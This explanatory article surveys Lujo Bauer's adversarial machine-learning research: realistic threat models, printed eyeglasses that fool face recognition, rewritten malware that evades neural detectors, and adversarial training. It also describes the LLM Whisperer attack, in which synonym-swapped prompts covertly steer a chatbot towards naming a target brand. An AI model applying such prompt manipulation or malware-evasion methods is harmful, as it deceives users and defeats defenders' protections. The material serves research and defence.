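# Lujo Bauer on realistic threat models and the practical robustness of machine learning

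## What Bauer means by a realistic attack

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to stop them. Lujo Bauer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked in this field since the mid-2010s. He is interested in whether someone with a real attacker's means could fool a system in use without anybody noticing.

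Bauer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Yale in 1997 and a doctorate at Princeton in 2003, according to a University of Pittsburgh profile, *Lujo Bauer*. His homepage, also titled *Lujo Bauer*, lists him as a professor of electrical and computer engineering and of computer science, and co-director of the Future Enterprise Security Initiative at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute. He came to machine learning from other parts of security. Much of his earlier work concerned access control (the rules and mechanisms that govern who may open which file or door) and usable security, the study of whether ordinary people can use the protections engineers give them. His publications include work on photo-sharing permissions and password meters. A biography in SoS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms*, the web page of a project that Bauer led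 and the US National Security Agency sponsored, mentions an interest in "narrowing the gap between a formal model and a practical, usable system", which also describes his machine learning work rather well.

### Adversarial examples

In the 2019 lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning: Curiosity, Benefit, or Threat?*, Bauer started with three photographs and an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The network correctly labelled the pictures a lion (with a probability of 0.99), a race car (0.74) and a traffic light (0.99). Bauer then showed barely changed copies of the pictures, which the same network labelled a pelican (0.85), a speedboat (0.92) and jeans (0.89). The next slide showed the difference between each copy and its original, amplified threefold.

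The trick works because of how a classifier produces its answer. To the network, a picture *x* is a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network *f* turns this list into another list, with one probability for each class it has: so much for lion, so much for pelican, and so on. The label is the class with the highest probability. Someone who has a copy of the network can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the probability of "pelican" up or down. No single nudge matters much. But a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and the nudges add up. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change *r* that makes

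distance( *f*(*x* + *r*), *c* )

as small as possible, where *c* is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, while keeping *r* itself small. Bauer made his copies with an early method of this kind, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. An evasion attack feeds such inputs to a model that is already trained and in use. If the input is a picture of a lion, a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, such as "pelican", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label except "lion". *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), which Bauer co-wrote, uses the face-recognition terms for these two aims: impersonation, which means passing for a chosen person, and dodging, which means passing for anyone but oneself.

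Attackers also differ in what they know. The calculation above is a white-box attack because it requires knowing the network's internals. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

### "Is This an Attack?"

After showing the pictures, Bauer put up the differences again under the heading "Is This an Attack?" He answered with a checklist. What is the attack scenario? Does it constrain how the attacker can manipulate the input, or what the changed input may look like? A full set of answers to such questions is a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and of what the defender can notice.

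The lion meets none of this. Nobody has said who wants a lion to pass for a pelican, or what they would gain by it. Bauer's closing slide drew the moral that "attacks", in quotation marks, "may not be meaningful until we fix context". The slides do not lay out the steps from the checklist to that conclusion, but the argument seems to need these:

1. A system is secure or insecure only in relation to some attacker, who has some aim.
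2. Every such attacker works under limits. There are things the attacker cannot touch, and things the attacker cannot do without somebody noticing.
3. A misclassification that ignores those limits may be one that no attacker in the scenario could bring about.
4. So a misclassification produced without those limits does not yet show a threat.

Most people in computer security would accept the first premise. A bicycle lock that stops an opportunist may do nothing against a thief with an angle grinder, so it would be odd to call the lock simply "secure" or "insecure". The second premise is hard to deny. The argument depends mostly on the third, and whether that premise holds depends on the case.

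Some attackers can edit the image file itself. Anyone who uploads a picture to a website that screens pictures automatically controls every pixel of it, and could use the method that turned the lion into a pelican more or less as it stands. This settles whether the attacker can manipulate the input, but the other questions remain. If no human will ever look at the picture, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. If people will look at it, the altered picture must still be worth showing them. It also matters what else the attacker could do. An intruder who has broken into the connection between a door camera and a face-recognition system could adjust the pixels of each frame, but it would be easier to replace the frame with a photograph of an employee.

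Bauer and his co-authors have mostly had in mind an attacker who can only stand in front of the camera. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), by Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula, Bauer and Michael Reiter, describes attackers who can manipulate the physical objects that appear in an image but not the image itself. Bauer's checklist for face recognition added that the attacker can change physical objects only in a limited way and cannot control the camera's position or the lighting. It also required that neither the defender nor anyone else looking on notice the attack, which Bauer said should be measured by user study.

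The first two of these conditions amount to physical realizability, the requirement that an attack work through real objects that a camera records. The third is inconspicuousness. Together, the three conditions rule out nearly everything that made the attack on the lion image easy. This attacker cannot change the pixels of the wall behind them, and an alteration fitted to one exact photograph is of little use because, as Bauer pointed out, two images of the same face are almost never the same. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the altered lion about whether this attacker would succeed. Bauer and his colleagues had to test that in separate experiments with printed eyeglass frames, which worked.

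Bauer's checklist sets out what researchers must show before they call something a threat, but he did not use it to dismiss adversarial examples as laboratory curiosities. On his closing slide, he stated that real attacks exist even in a practical, constrained context, and his last point extended similar principles to other domains, such as malware and spam detection.

### Whose view, and how strong

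The checklist and the line about fixing context are Bauer's own, from a lecture he gave under his name alone, although the slides credit collaborators for the experiments. On his homepage he uses the plural, writing that "we study" whether an adversary can fool classifiers "in practical settings without arousing the suspicion of a human". The rest comes from joint work, and people outside the group can't tell who contributed which idea. The project page sets the same two requirements, that attacks be practically realizable and inconspicuous. Bauer was the project's lead investigator, so it is reasonable to attribute that position to him.

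Sharif, Bauer's co-author on the eyeglass work, made a blunter version of the claim in a 2019 doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*. Sharif observed that most research on evasion had explored changes capped by an Lp-norm, one of a family of measures of how large a change is, and wrote that from the standpoint of computer security such attacks "have limited practical implications". Bauer's "may not be meaningful until" is milder. Bauer leaves open that a norm-capped attack could matter once somebody supplies the scenario, as the example of the uploaded picture suggests it sometimes would.

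Many security engineers would resist even the milder claim, because it is generally safer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. They would expect a classifier that withstands someone who can set every pixel to also withstand someone in odd glasses.

This would be a good reply if researchers could test against attackers without limits, but they cannot. An attacker with no limits could replace the lion with a pelican, and the network would be right to call it a pelican. Every experiment therefore limits the changes it allows, and that limit is a claim about the attacker. A typical norm cap allows faint changes spread over the whole picture, while the person at the camera can make strong changes confined to a small patch of the face. Neither set of changes includes the other, so a classifier could resist every change the norm cap allows and still be fooled by the person at the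 camera, in which case the norm cap was not the cautious assumption it was supposed to be.

There is a little evidence that this happens. SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #16*, a progress report on the project that Bauer led with Matt Fredrikson, describes attempts to harden networks by pruning, which here meant removing internal features that adversarial examples depend on but ordinary classification does not. The experiments suggested that this was possible for norm-bounded attacks. The report says that physical attacks, though, "may" rely on different features, which the team could not remove without significantly harming the network's performance. It gives no figures, and its support for Bauer's argument is only tentative.

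Bauer and his co-authors are much closer to the engineers on what an attacker knows than on what an attacker can reach. In the first eyeglass paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) concentrated on white-box systems and also showed that similar techniques could work in black-box settings. Bauer took the same approach to defences in the lecture. He considered a defender who installs a second program to detect adversarial eyeglasses, and he required a new attack to fool the face recogniser and the detector at once. The new attack did so in tests on image files. A defence tested only against attacks that predate it has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who knows of the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

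The typical attacker in this work therefore knows a lot about the system but can change very little. That combination is defensible, since secrets about a system tend to leak while the laws of optics do not change. But the researcher who writes the scenario still chooses its limits, such as that the attacker cannot move the lamp. The checklist lists the questions a researcher should answer, but gives no method for checking whether the answers describe any real attacker.

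### Generative AI

By 2023 the systems attracting most attention generated text and images rather than sorting inputs into classes. That year CyLab published an article on *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, a paper by Lucas, Pai and colleagues in Bauer's group, which included a remark by Bauer about these newer systems. SoS-VO's summary, *Researchers Develop Adversarial Training Methods to Improve Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection Software*, briefly paraphrases him as noting that for some of the newest machine-learning technologies, such as generative AI, the first step is determining the threat model. The remark is about the order in which to do the work, not about how vulnerable generative systems are.

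Specifying what an attacker wants matters more for chatbots than for classifiers. A classifier that labels a lion a pelican is clearly wrong, even if nobody can say who would benefit from the error. But if someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, many answers are acceptable and there is usually no single right one, so we can't say what counts as a successful attack until we know the attacker's goal.

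*LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Bauer co-wrote, illustrates this first step. It studies people who get their chatbot prompts from someone else, such as a website that collects useful prompts or a service that offers to improve them. The attacker supplies the prompts and wants the chatbot to mention some target, such as a brand, more often than it otherwise would, though not necessarily more often than every rival. The attacker cannot change the model's weights (or has good reason not to, because retraining is expensive) and cannot insert an operator's standing instructions, but can test prompts on the model before suggesting them. Neither the prompt nor the response may make the user suspicious.

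Within those limits, the team replaced a few words of ordinary prompts with synonyms. Existing synonym dictionaries produced swaps that people could detect, so the researchers compiled their own. In the best case, the altered prompt made the model 78.3 percentage points more likely to mention the target. In the team's user study, half of the participants received altered prompts for a shopping task and half received the originals. Participants could not tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and those with altered prompts were more likely to notice the target brand in the responses.

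The 78.3 points are a maximum, and the user study covered only shopping, not the political topics on which the team also tested the models. Lin and colleagues call their threat model "new (but realistic)". To support "realistic", they point to products that already suggest prompts to users, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Those products show that a supplier of prompts has the opportunity to carry out this attack, but neither the synonym experiments nor the user study could show whether any supplier has done so.

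## Fooling face recognition with printed eyeglasses

The eyeglass attack grew out of the method that made a classifier label a lion as a pelican. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first tried that method on image files of faces, where the attacker could alter any pixel of the face. Every attempt succeeded, and the changes were probably too faint to see, since pixels on the face shifted by only 1.7 on average. But when the team printed a pattern and scanned it back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, which would have drowned out such small changes in a printed version of the attack.

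### One constraint at a time

The team therefore added constraints to the calculation, which Bauer later presented one by one in the lecture. The first was that the attacker could recolour only a pair of thick eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. Many people wear glasses, so frames are a plausible place for a pattern, and anyone with an inkjet printer can make one. In exchange, the team dropped the requirement that the change be faint, since brightly coloured frames still look like glasses.

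Next came smoothness. On real objects, neighbouring points mostly have similar colours, and cameras are bad at recording abrupt jumps between adjacent pixels. The team penalised a pattern *r* for its total variation,

TV(*r*) = Σ √( (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *r*(*i* + 1, *j*))² + (*r*(*i*, *j*) − *r*(*i*, *j* + 1))² )

where *r*(*i*, *j*) is the colour of the pixel at position (*i*, *j*). The formula compares each pixel with its next neighbour in both directions and adds up the differences. A speckled pattern scores high and a gently shaded one scores low.

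Printers also can't reproduce every colour. The team printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the results to 30 printable colours. The non-printability score of a pixel *p* is the product of its distances from all of them:

NPS(*p*) = |*p* − *p*₁| × |*p* − *p*₂| × … × |*p* − *p*₃₀|

A product is zero if any factor is zero, so a pixel that matches any printable colour scores zero, while a pixel far from all 30 scores high. The score of the whole pattern is the sum of its pixels' scores.

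Finally, the pattern had to survive small changes in pose and expression. Instead of fitting it to one photograph, the team looked for a single pattern that worked on a whole set *X* of photographs of the attacker. Putting all this together, someone who wants to impersonate person *c* looks for the pattern *r* that makes

Σ loss( *f*(*x* + *r*), *c* ) + κ₁ · TV(*r*) + κ₂ · NPS(*r*)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every photograph *x* in *X*. The loss is low when the network *f* gives *c* a high probability, so the first term favours patterns that make the attacker pass for *c* in all the photographs. The second term counts against rough patterns and the third against unprintable ones. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability matter compared with fooling the network. For dodging, *c* is the attacker's own identity and the loss gets a minus sign, so that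 the attacker tries to make it large.

### Three wearers, two networks

Bauer, Bhagavatula and Sharif wore the glasses themselves. Each printed front cost about 22 cents. The three stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. They knew the internals of both networks they attacked, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Without the glasses, both networks identified all three correctly in every photograph.

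The table gives the share of photographs in which each attack by Sharif and colleagues succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold that a careful operator might set.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
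| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97% | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80% | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging nearly always worked. The success of impersonation depended heavily on the target, which the team had chosen at random. In the lecture, Bauer showed two of the six impersonations, Bauer as Malkovich and Sharif as Daly, which were the most successful in the table. Against the smaller network, none of Sharif's dodging photographs worked with the ordinary frames, so Sharif needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image. The team suspected that this was because Sharif was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, which made the network likely to identify anybody in glasses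 as Sharif.

The black-box test used Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three best guesses and a confidence score for each. The team trained it on the same ten people, started from randomly coloured frames, and repeatedly adjusted them towards the best-scoring frames so far. All four attempted impersonations succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the attacker and target. The team added these glasses to image files digitally and did not print them.

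### Learning what ordinary glasses look like

The 2016 formula uses smoothness as a rough stand-in for whether a bystander would find the glasses odd, which it does not measure directly. Bauer's checklist includes a user study, which the team left for later work.

Bauer and his colleagues first looked for better formulas to define "inconspicuous". They tried adjusting solid colours gradually and using symmetrical or repetitive patterns, but had limited success, partly because real eyeglasses aren't necessarily symmetrical. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, they gave up on a definition and used examples instead. They collected pictures of real eyeglasses from the web and transferred the colours and textures to a single frame shape, which gave them 16,680 training images.

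They then trained two networks against each other, as in a standard generative adversarial network. A generator turned random numbers into frame patterns. A discriminator learned to tell those patterns from the real designs, and the generator learned to produce patterns that the discriminator classed as real. The team added a second training objective. They pasted each generated pattern onto photographs of the attacker, ran the photographs through the face recogniser, and adjusted the generator towards patterns that made the recogniser fail. At each step, they gave realism a quarter of the weight and fooling the recogniser three quarters.

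The same three people tested the new glasses on small and large versions of two network designs, VGG and OpenFace. On average, dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method, and impersonation succeeded in 68%, compared with 31%. The impersonation figure overstates how well the attack would work for someone who has to impersonate a particular person, such as a burglar who needs one employee's access. When a target proved too hard, the team drew another at random, and they went through 22 targets to get 12 results.

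In the user study, 301 people in the United States each looked at 30 pictures of frames, half of them real designs, and labelled each one as real or algorithm-generated. They labelled 61% of the real designs as real, compared with 47% of the new attack glasses. As a group, the attack glasses therefore failed the test the team had set for being inconspicuous, which was that participants call them real about as often as the real designs.

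The claim that the glasses are inconspicuous therefore rests on the best pairs. Among patterns made for physical attacks, participants marked the most convincing 14% as real at least 60% of the time, which matches the better half of the real designs. This is a fair argument, since an attacker needs only one pair. It is harder to say whether a guard would notice the glasses. Participants judged flat pictures of frames, while a guard would see a person with printed paper stuck to their glasses. But participants knew that some of the designs were artificial, and a guard would have no particular reason to inspect anyone's eyewear.

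### Turning the head and moving the lamp

The team also fitted a logistic regression to all the images from the physical tests to measure how the wearer's pose affected the attack. For the VGG networks, each degree of yaw (turning the head left or right) multiplied the odds of success by 0.94. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The paper's table of estimates lists the factor under odds, which are what a logistic regression models, but Bauer's slide applies it to the success rate and the paper's text loosely uses the word "likelihood".

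Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time when the wearer faces the camera, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each degree of turn multiplies the odds by 0.94, so a 20-degree turn multiplies them by about 0.29. That leaves odds of 2.6 to 1, or a success rate of about 72%. Mistakenly applying the factor to the success rate would give 26%. The 72% figure extrapolates somewhat, because the wearers' heads covered only about 17 degrees of yaw on average in the photographs used to make the glasses. Against OpenFace, tilting the head up or down helped the attacker, multiplying the odds by about 1.12 per degree.

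To test lighting, the team put a lamp to one side of the wearer and varied the light from roughly that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. When they included these lighting changes in the generator's training, dodging succeeded in 96% of frames. Sharif then repeated the dodging attacks with glasses made without allowing for lighting, and the average success rate fell from 88% to 40%. This comparison involved one wearer and was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.06), but the drop was in the expected direction.

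Other glasses worked for people whose photographs were not used to make them. After training on 100 people, the team produced sets of ten pairs that let 92% of the remaining subjects dodge the large VGG network and 94% dodge the large OpenFace network. These figures come only from tests on image files, and a subject counted as a success if any one of the ten pairs worked. The team also chose the ten from a hundred candidates by their success on the same test photographs, so the glasses would probably work somewhat less well for a new group of people.

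### A detector, and an attack designed to fool it

The team had given the face recognisers in the 2019 tests some protection by training them on extra photographs with harmless generated glasses pasted on, so that unfamiliar eyewear alone would rarely cause errors. They then added a detector, a separate network that uses the VGG network's intermediate calculations to classify whether the input is an attack. In tests on 20 people who had not appeared in its training, the detector caught every attack image and raised no false alarms.

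Those attacks did not account for the detector. For the adaptive attack Bauer described in the lecture, the team also trained the generator to fool the detector. Dodging still succeeded every time. Impersonation succeeded in all attempts against the small VGG network and in 90% of attempts against the large one, about the same as without a detector. The glasses became slightly less convincing, with participants marking 43% of them as real instead of 49%.

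It is unknown whether the new attack would work when printed, because it was tested in image files, where every colour reaches the network exactly as designed. Nobody retrained the detector on the new glasses either, so the attack was not tested against a defender who adapts to it.

Sharif tried a different defence in the 2019 thesis, which Bauer co-supervised. Several classifiers are trained to disagree with one another about adversarial examples and then vote on each image, which makes it hard for any wrong answer to get enough votes. Sharif reports that this resisted the generated eyeglasses better than the best earlier defences.

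### Newer attacks on newer systems

Operators of today's face-recognition systems could object that three researchers in a controlled room fooled networks they had trained themselves, with no check for a live face. Research from 2025 and 2026 counters part of this objection and strengthens the rest.

Attackers don't need knowledge of the network, at least for dodging. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a forehead patch using only the similarity scores returned by ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser. Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63–72% of frames, and FaceNet, an older network that the team had not used to design the patch, in 92–99%. However, FaceNet seems easy to confuse, since a piece of a stranger's forehead fooled it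 about two times in three in digital tests.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face-recognition camera whose workings they could not inspect. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth. The phone displayed a pattern that the team had computed using other networks. The camera failed to identify the volunteers in 48% or 56% of trials, depending on the version of the attack. Patterns from earlier methods, displayed the same way, caused failures in 24–28% of trials. The group of volunteers was small, but the researchers were attacking a system they had not built.

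Newer networks are harder to fool. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted patterns on the faces of 20 people and tested 1,120 photographs on ten networks. With the best pattern, average accuracy at recognising that two photographs showed the same person fell from 99.5% to 80.2%. Two versions of FaceNet dropped to around 50%, but all three transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%. The team used one pattern for every face, so we can't tell from this result how accurate transformers would be against glasses designed for one wearer by someone who knew the network's internals.

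The same experiment suggests that simulations can overstate an attack's effect. Average accuracy fell to 26% when Borsukiewicz and colleagues had an image generator apply that pattern to photographs, but it was 80% on real painted faces. Bauer's group never printed the glasses for the Face++ test, the shared sets of ten or the detector test, so those results could also be weaker with real glasses.

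There is less evidence on liveness checks. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide faces from recognition systems, notes that anti-spoofing defences can detect flat accessories, and that these accessories are also less effective against commercial systems. The survey also describes AT3D, an attack in which people wearing 3D-printed textured pieces on their faces got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems.

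Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a sheet of glass to reflect a second face over the first. Three liveness detectors passed roughly 80–96% of the attack images. But the researchers used faces on a laptop screen in place of live people, and the detectors, which are supposed to reject faces on screens, passed about 90–95% of those even without the reflection. The reflection was also a poor way to impersonate anyone. Even when set loosely enough to accept 5% of strangers, no face recogniser matched more than 9.3% of frames to the intended person.

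Printed eyeglasses might get past a check designed to catch photographs, screens and masks, because the person wearing them is alive and in front of the camera. Neither eyeglass paper tested this.

Inconspicuousness has received the least attention. Wei and colleagues observe that even for methods intended to be inconspicuous, researchers largely argue the point qualitatively instead of measuring it. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025), which concerns near-infrared cameras, calls visible artefacts inevitable in printed attacks. A painted face or a patterned forehead might get past an unattended camera, but a guard would surely notice it. The recent experiments support the claim that physical patterns can stop some current systems from recognising people, though less reliably with the best networks. The main evidence that people nearby would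 not notice the patterns is still the 2019 user study, whose participants saw only pictures of frames.

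## Malware detectors and attackers who adapt

Hardly anyone looks at the bytes of a program, whereas a guard may notice a patterned forehead. An attacker can therefore change a malware file as drastically as they like to get it past a detector, as long as it still runs and does its job. A keylogger, for example, must still record keystrokes and send them out. This is difficult because a program may crash if even one byte is altered, while a photograph of a lion still shows a lion after one pixel is changed.

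An Lp-norm can't measure whether a change preserves a program's behaviour, because changing one byte can break the program and rewriting much of the file can leave its behaviour unchanged. Bauer and his co-authors instead restrict the attacker to functionality-preserving changes, which alter a program's bytes but not what it does. Some replace instructions with equivalent ones or reorder them where the order doesn't matter. Others move code elsewhere in the file. Security researchers first built tools to make such changes as a defence, because an attack that relies on the layout of one copy of a program may fail on a copy with a different layout.

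### Rewriting working code

*Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, including Bauer, 2019; final version 2021) presents an attack on neural networks that classify a program from its raw bytes before anyone runs it. Earlier attacks on such networks had mostly added misleading bytes to parts of the file that never run, such as the end. A defender can blank out those parts before classifying the file. When the team did so, the success rate of one attack that appended bytes fell from nearly 100% to below 15% in most cases. The new attack kept working because it altered code that the program uses.

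The white-box version goes through a program one function at a time. It picks a safe change at random, calculates whether the change would push the network's verdict towards "harmless", and keeps it only if so. It repeats this for up to 200 passes. The black-box version can't do this calculation, so it queries the detector for a new score after each change.

The team tested three networks. It trained AvastNet and MalConv on programs from a collection of 278,316 and obtained Endgame from other researchers. Detectors are useful only if they rarely flag harmless software, so the team set each network's threshold to allow one false alarm per thousand harmless programs. At that setting, AvastNet and MalConv caught 94–96% of malware.

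When the team made 200 random variants of each of 100 malicious programs, no more than four of the programs got past any network. Guided rewriting worked far better. The strongest white-box attack, which combined both kinds of change and made files up to 5% larger, got all 100 programs past both MalConv and AvastNet within ten attempts. Single attempts succeeded 97% of the time against MalConv and 95% against AvastNet. In the black-box tests, with three attempts per program, 95% of programs got past MalConv, 92% past AvastNet and 59% past Endgame.

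The team also submitted rewritten malware to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with 68 commercial antivirus products. Of these, 55 flagged a typical original, and 33–36 flagged a typical rewritten version. One popular product, whose vendor says it uses machine learning, classified 85% of the programs rewritten by one version of the attack as harmless.

That 85% is the worst result for any product. About half of the 68 products still flagged a typical rewritten file. Random rewriting also lowered the typical count to 43, so more than half of the overall drop required no calculation aimed at a neural network. The team suspected that some products relied on fragile methods such as signatures, which are stored patterns from known malware. Products whose vendors advertised machine learning did badly too. Of 15 such products, 12 flagged a typical original and 7–9 flagged a typical rewritten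 version.

All this assumes that the rewritten malware still worked. The team ran ten malicious programs in a sealed test environment before and after rewriting them, and each program tried to reach the same files and internet addresses both times. When the team later processed many more programs, they found a bug that could occasionally have broken some of them. Fixing it did not noticeably reduce the attack's success.

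### The case for defences without machine learning

Lucas and colleagues looked for defences against their own attack. One defence converts every program to a standard form before classifying it, which undoes changes made in place. This cut the success rate of the in-place attack against Endgame from 62% to 3%. It doesn't stop attacks that move code around, because attackers can disguise those changes so that a defender can't safely reverse them.

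Another defence was to blank out a random quarter of the bytes in a program's code before classifying it. This cut the strongest attack's success rates from 83–100% to 0–20%, which seems to be the basis for the paper's statement that some defences foil over 80% of attempts. The team expected an adaptive attacker to get round this by looking for changes that work under many random blankings, much as the team had designed one pair of glasses to work across many photographs.

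Lucas and colleagues tested the defence again in the 2023 paper on adversarial training. With the defence in place, attacks that move code still succeeded 65% of the time, down from 86%, and the detector caught only 56% of ordinary malware, down from 96%. The earlier test had used different data and reported plain accuracy, which can stay high even when detection falls sharply under a strict limit on false alarms.

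In *Malware Makeover*, Bauer and his coauthors conclude that detection systems should not rely on machine learning alone and should add methods that do not use it. As an example, they suggest software that uses templates to reason about what a program's instructions do.

The team did not build or test such a combined system, and their results show that avoiding machine learning doesn't by itself make a method hard to fool. Signatures would be little use against this attack because it produces a different file each time. The best argument for the recommendation is that the attacker has to preserve what the malware does. A rewritten keylogger still logs keys, so a defence that monitors running programs can use the same evidence as before. Lucas and colleagues expected their changes not to affect that kind of analysis, although attackers have other ways to hide from it.

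Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) observe that malware detection increasingly relies on systems that combine signatures with machine learning, but that developers typically build the two parts separately. They studied the effects of including signature-based detection in the model's training pipeline.

### Training on disguised malware

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which means training a network on such examples with the correct labels. For a detector *f* with internal settings *θ*, the aim is to find the *θ* that makes

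Σ [ λ · max L( *f*(*x*′, *θ*), *y* ) + (1 − λ) · L( *f*(*x*, *θ*), *y* ) ]

as small as possible. The sum runs over the training programs *x*, each with its correct label *y*, and the loss L is high when the detector is wrong. The maximum is over all the disguised versions *x*′ that the attacker could make, so the first term measures performance against the best disguise and the second performance on the unaltered program. The constant λ, usually one half, sets the balance between them.

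Finding the best disguise for a program requires rerunning the attack as the network changes during training. In *Malware Makeover*, the in-place attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data would have required four disguised programs in each of 55,000 batches, which would have taken about 31 years of computing.

In the 2023 paper, Lucas and colleagues made this practical mainly by using weaker attacks. Most successful attacks that moved code had worked on the first pass, so the team stopped after one to ten passes instead of 200. They also made the in-place attack 16 times faster by fixing inefficient code, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. Training then took one to ten days.

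The team also tried plain data augmentation, training on randomly rewritten programs. This reduced the success rate of the displacement attack, which moves code, only from 90% to 78%, while training on guided rewrites reduced it to 13%. Training on random in-place changes gave no protection against the in-place attack.

Adversarial training reduced the displacement attack's average success from 90% to 9%, across attacks that may enlarge the file by 1%, 3% or 5%. The paper reports a drop from 90% to 5% in the best case, but the group's next paper gives 5% only for the smallest of these attacks, which had succeeded 78% of the time before training. After training, the detector still caught about 95% of ordinary malware.

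### Training on programs that don't run

In 2024 the group found a faster method. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues stopped requiring the training examples to work as programs. Their method, GreedyBlock, finds the blocks of bytes that most influence the detector's output and overwrites them with misleading values. This usually breaks the file, but it takes much less time. During training the team also hid random parts of the input so that the network would be less likely to rely on a few bytes.

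The table gives the success rate that Lucas and colleagues reported for each attack against the most robust detector from each kind of training. For displacement and appending, it shows attacks allowed to enlarge the file by 5%. The last column gives the share of ordinary malware each detector catches when it falsely flags one in a thousand harmless programs.

| Trained on | In-place attack | Displacement attack | Appending attack | Malware caught |
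|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| In-place | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% |

The best GreedyBlock detector took about 929,000 seconds of computing, so the "hours" in the title means 258 hours, or nearly eleven days. Training on all three attacks took an estimated 173 days.

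The team picked this detector from 375 candidates by attacking them with the same 100 programs used to calculate the reported figures, so it would probably do slightly worse on new malware. All the tests used 32-bit Windows programs from a single collection.

Training on GreedyBlock's broken files protected the detector better than training on working malware did, even though those files would be useless to an attacker. This complicates Bauer's emphasis on realistic attacks a little. The test still had to use realistic attacks, because only attacks that leave the malware working could show whether the detector was safer.

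### Does the protection carry over?

Training on one attack sometimes protects against another. In the table, displacement training halves the success of the in-place attack, but in-place training barely affects the appending attack. GreedyBlock used none of the three attacks in training and resisted all of them. Its resistance to displacement and appending attacks is weaker evidence of general robustness, because the team had grouped the misleading bytes into blocks specifically to imitate those two attacks.

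The 2023 paper includes a better test. The team tested a detector trained on all three attacks on malware altered in ways it had not been trained on, using software from different researchers. It correctly classified 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector.

To compare this with the gains against familiar attacks, it helps to use a measure from Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. It divides the improvement by the room there was for improvement:

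relative gain = ( *R*after − *R*before ) / ( 100 − *R*before )

where *R* is the percentage of attacks that the detector withstands. Against displacement attacks, the 2023 detector went from 10% to 86%, a relative gain of 84%. Against the unfamiliar changes, the relative gain was 34%. The protection does carry over, but much of it is lost on the way.

Bostani and colleagues found a starker case among Android malware detectors. Training a neural network on one realistic attack added 63.6% robustness against that attack but 0.3% against another realistic attack. Training it on an unrealistic attack, which altered the detector's list of app features without producing a working app, added 59.3% and 48.4% against the same two attacks. This fits the GreedyBlock result, although unrealistic examples often made simpler classifiers worse at recognising ordinary malware.

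The result also depended on how the detector represented an app. With a shorter, denser list of features, training on the second realistic attack gave strong protection against both. So Bostani and colleagues have not shown that adversarial training always fails to carry over. Their detectors also differed from those of Bauer's group, which read raw bytes.

Bostani and colleagues also explicitly dispute a finding of the 2023 paper, in which Lucas and colleagues reported that most of the robustness came in the first 10,000 of 55,000 batches. Bostani and colleagues argue that more adversarial examples can bring substantial benefits. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because they varied the proportion of malware that they altered, while Lucas and colleagues varied how long they trained.

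*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) accepts that adversarial training works against the three attacks in the table, but describes newer attacks that alter a program's control-flow graph, the map of the routes that execution can take through the code. One of these, MalGuise, has a higher success rate than either attack from *Malware Makeover*. The MalGuise results come from detectors trained in the usual way, so they don't show how well a GreedyBlock detector would resist it.

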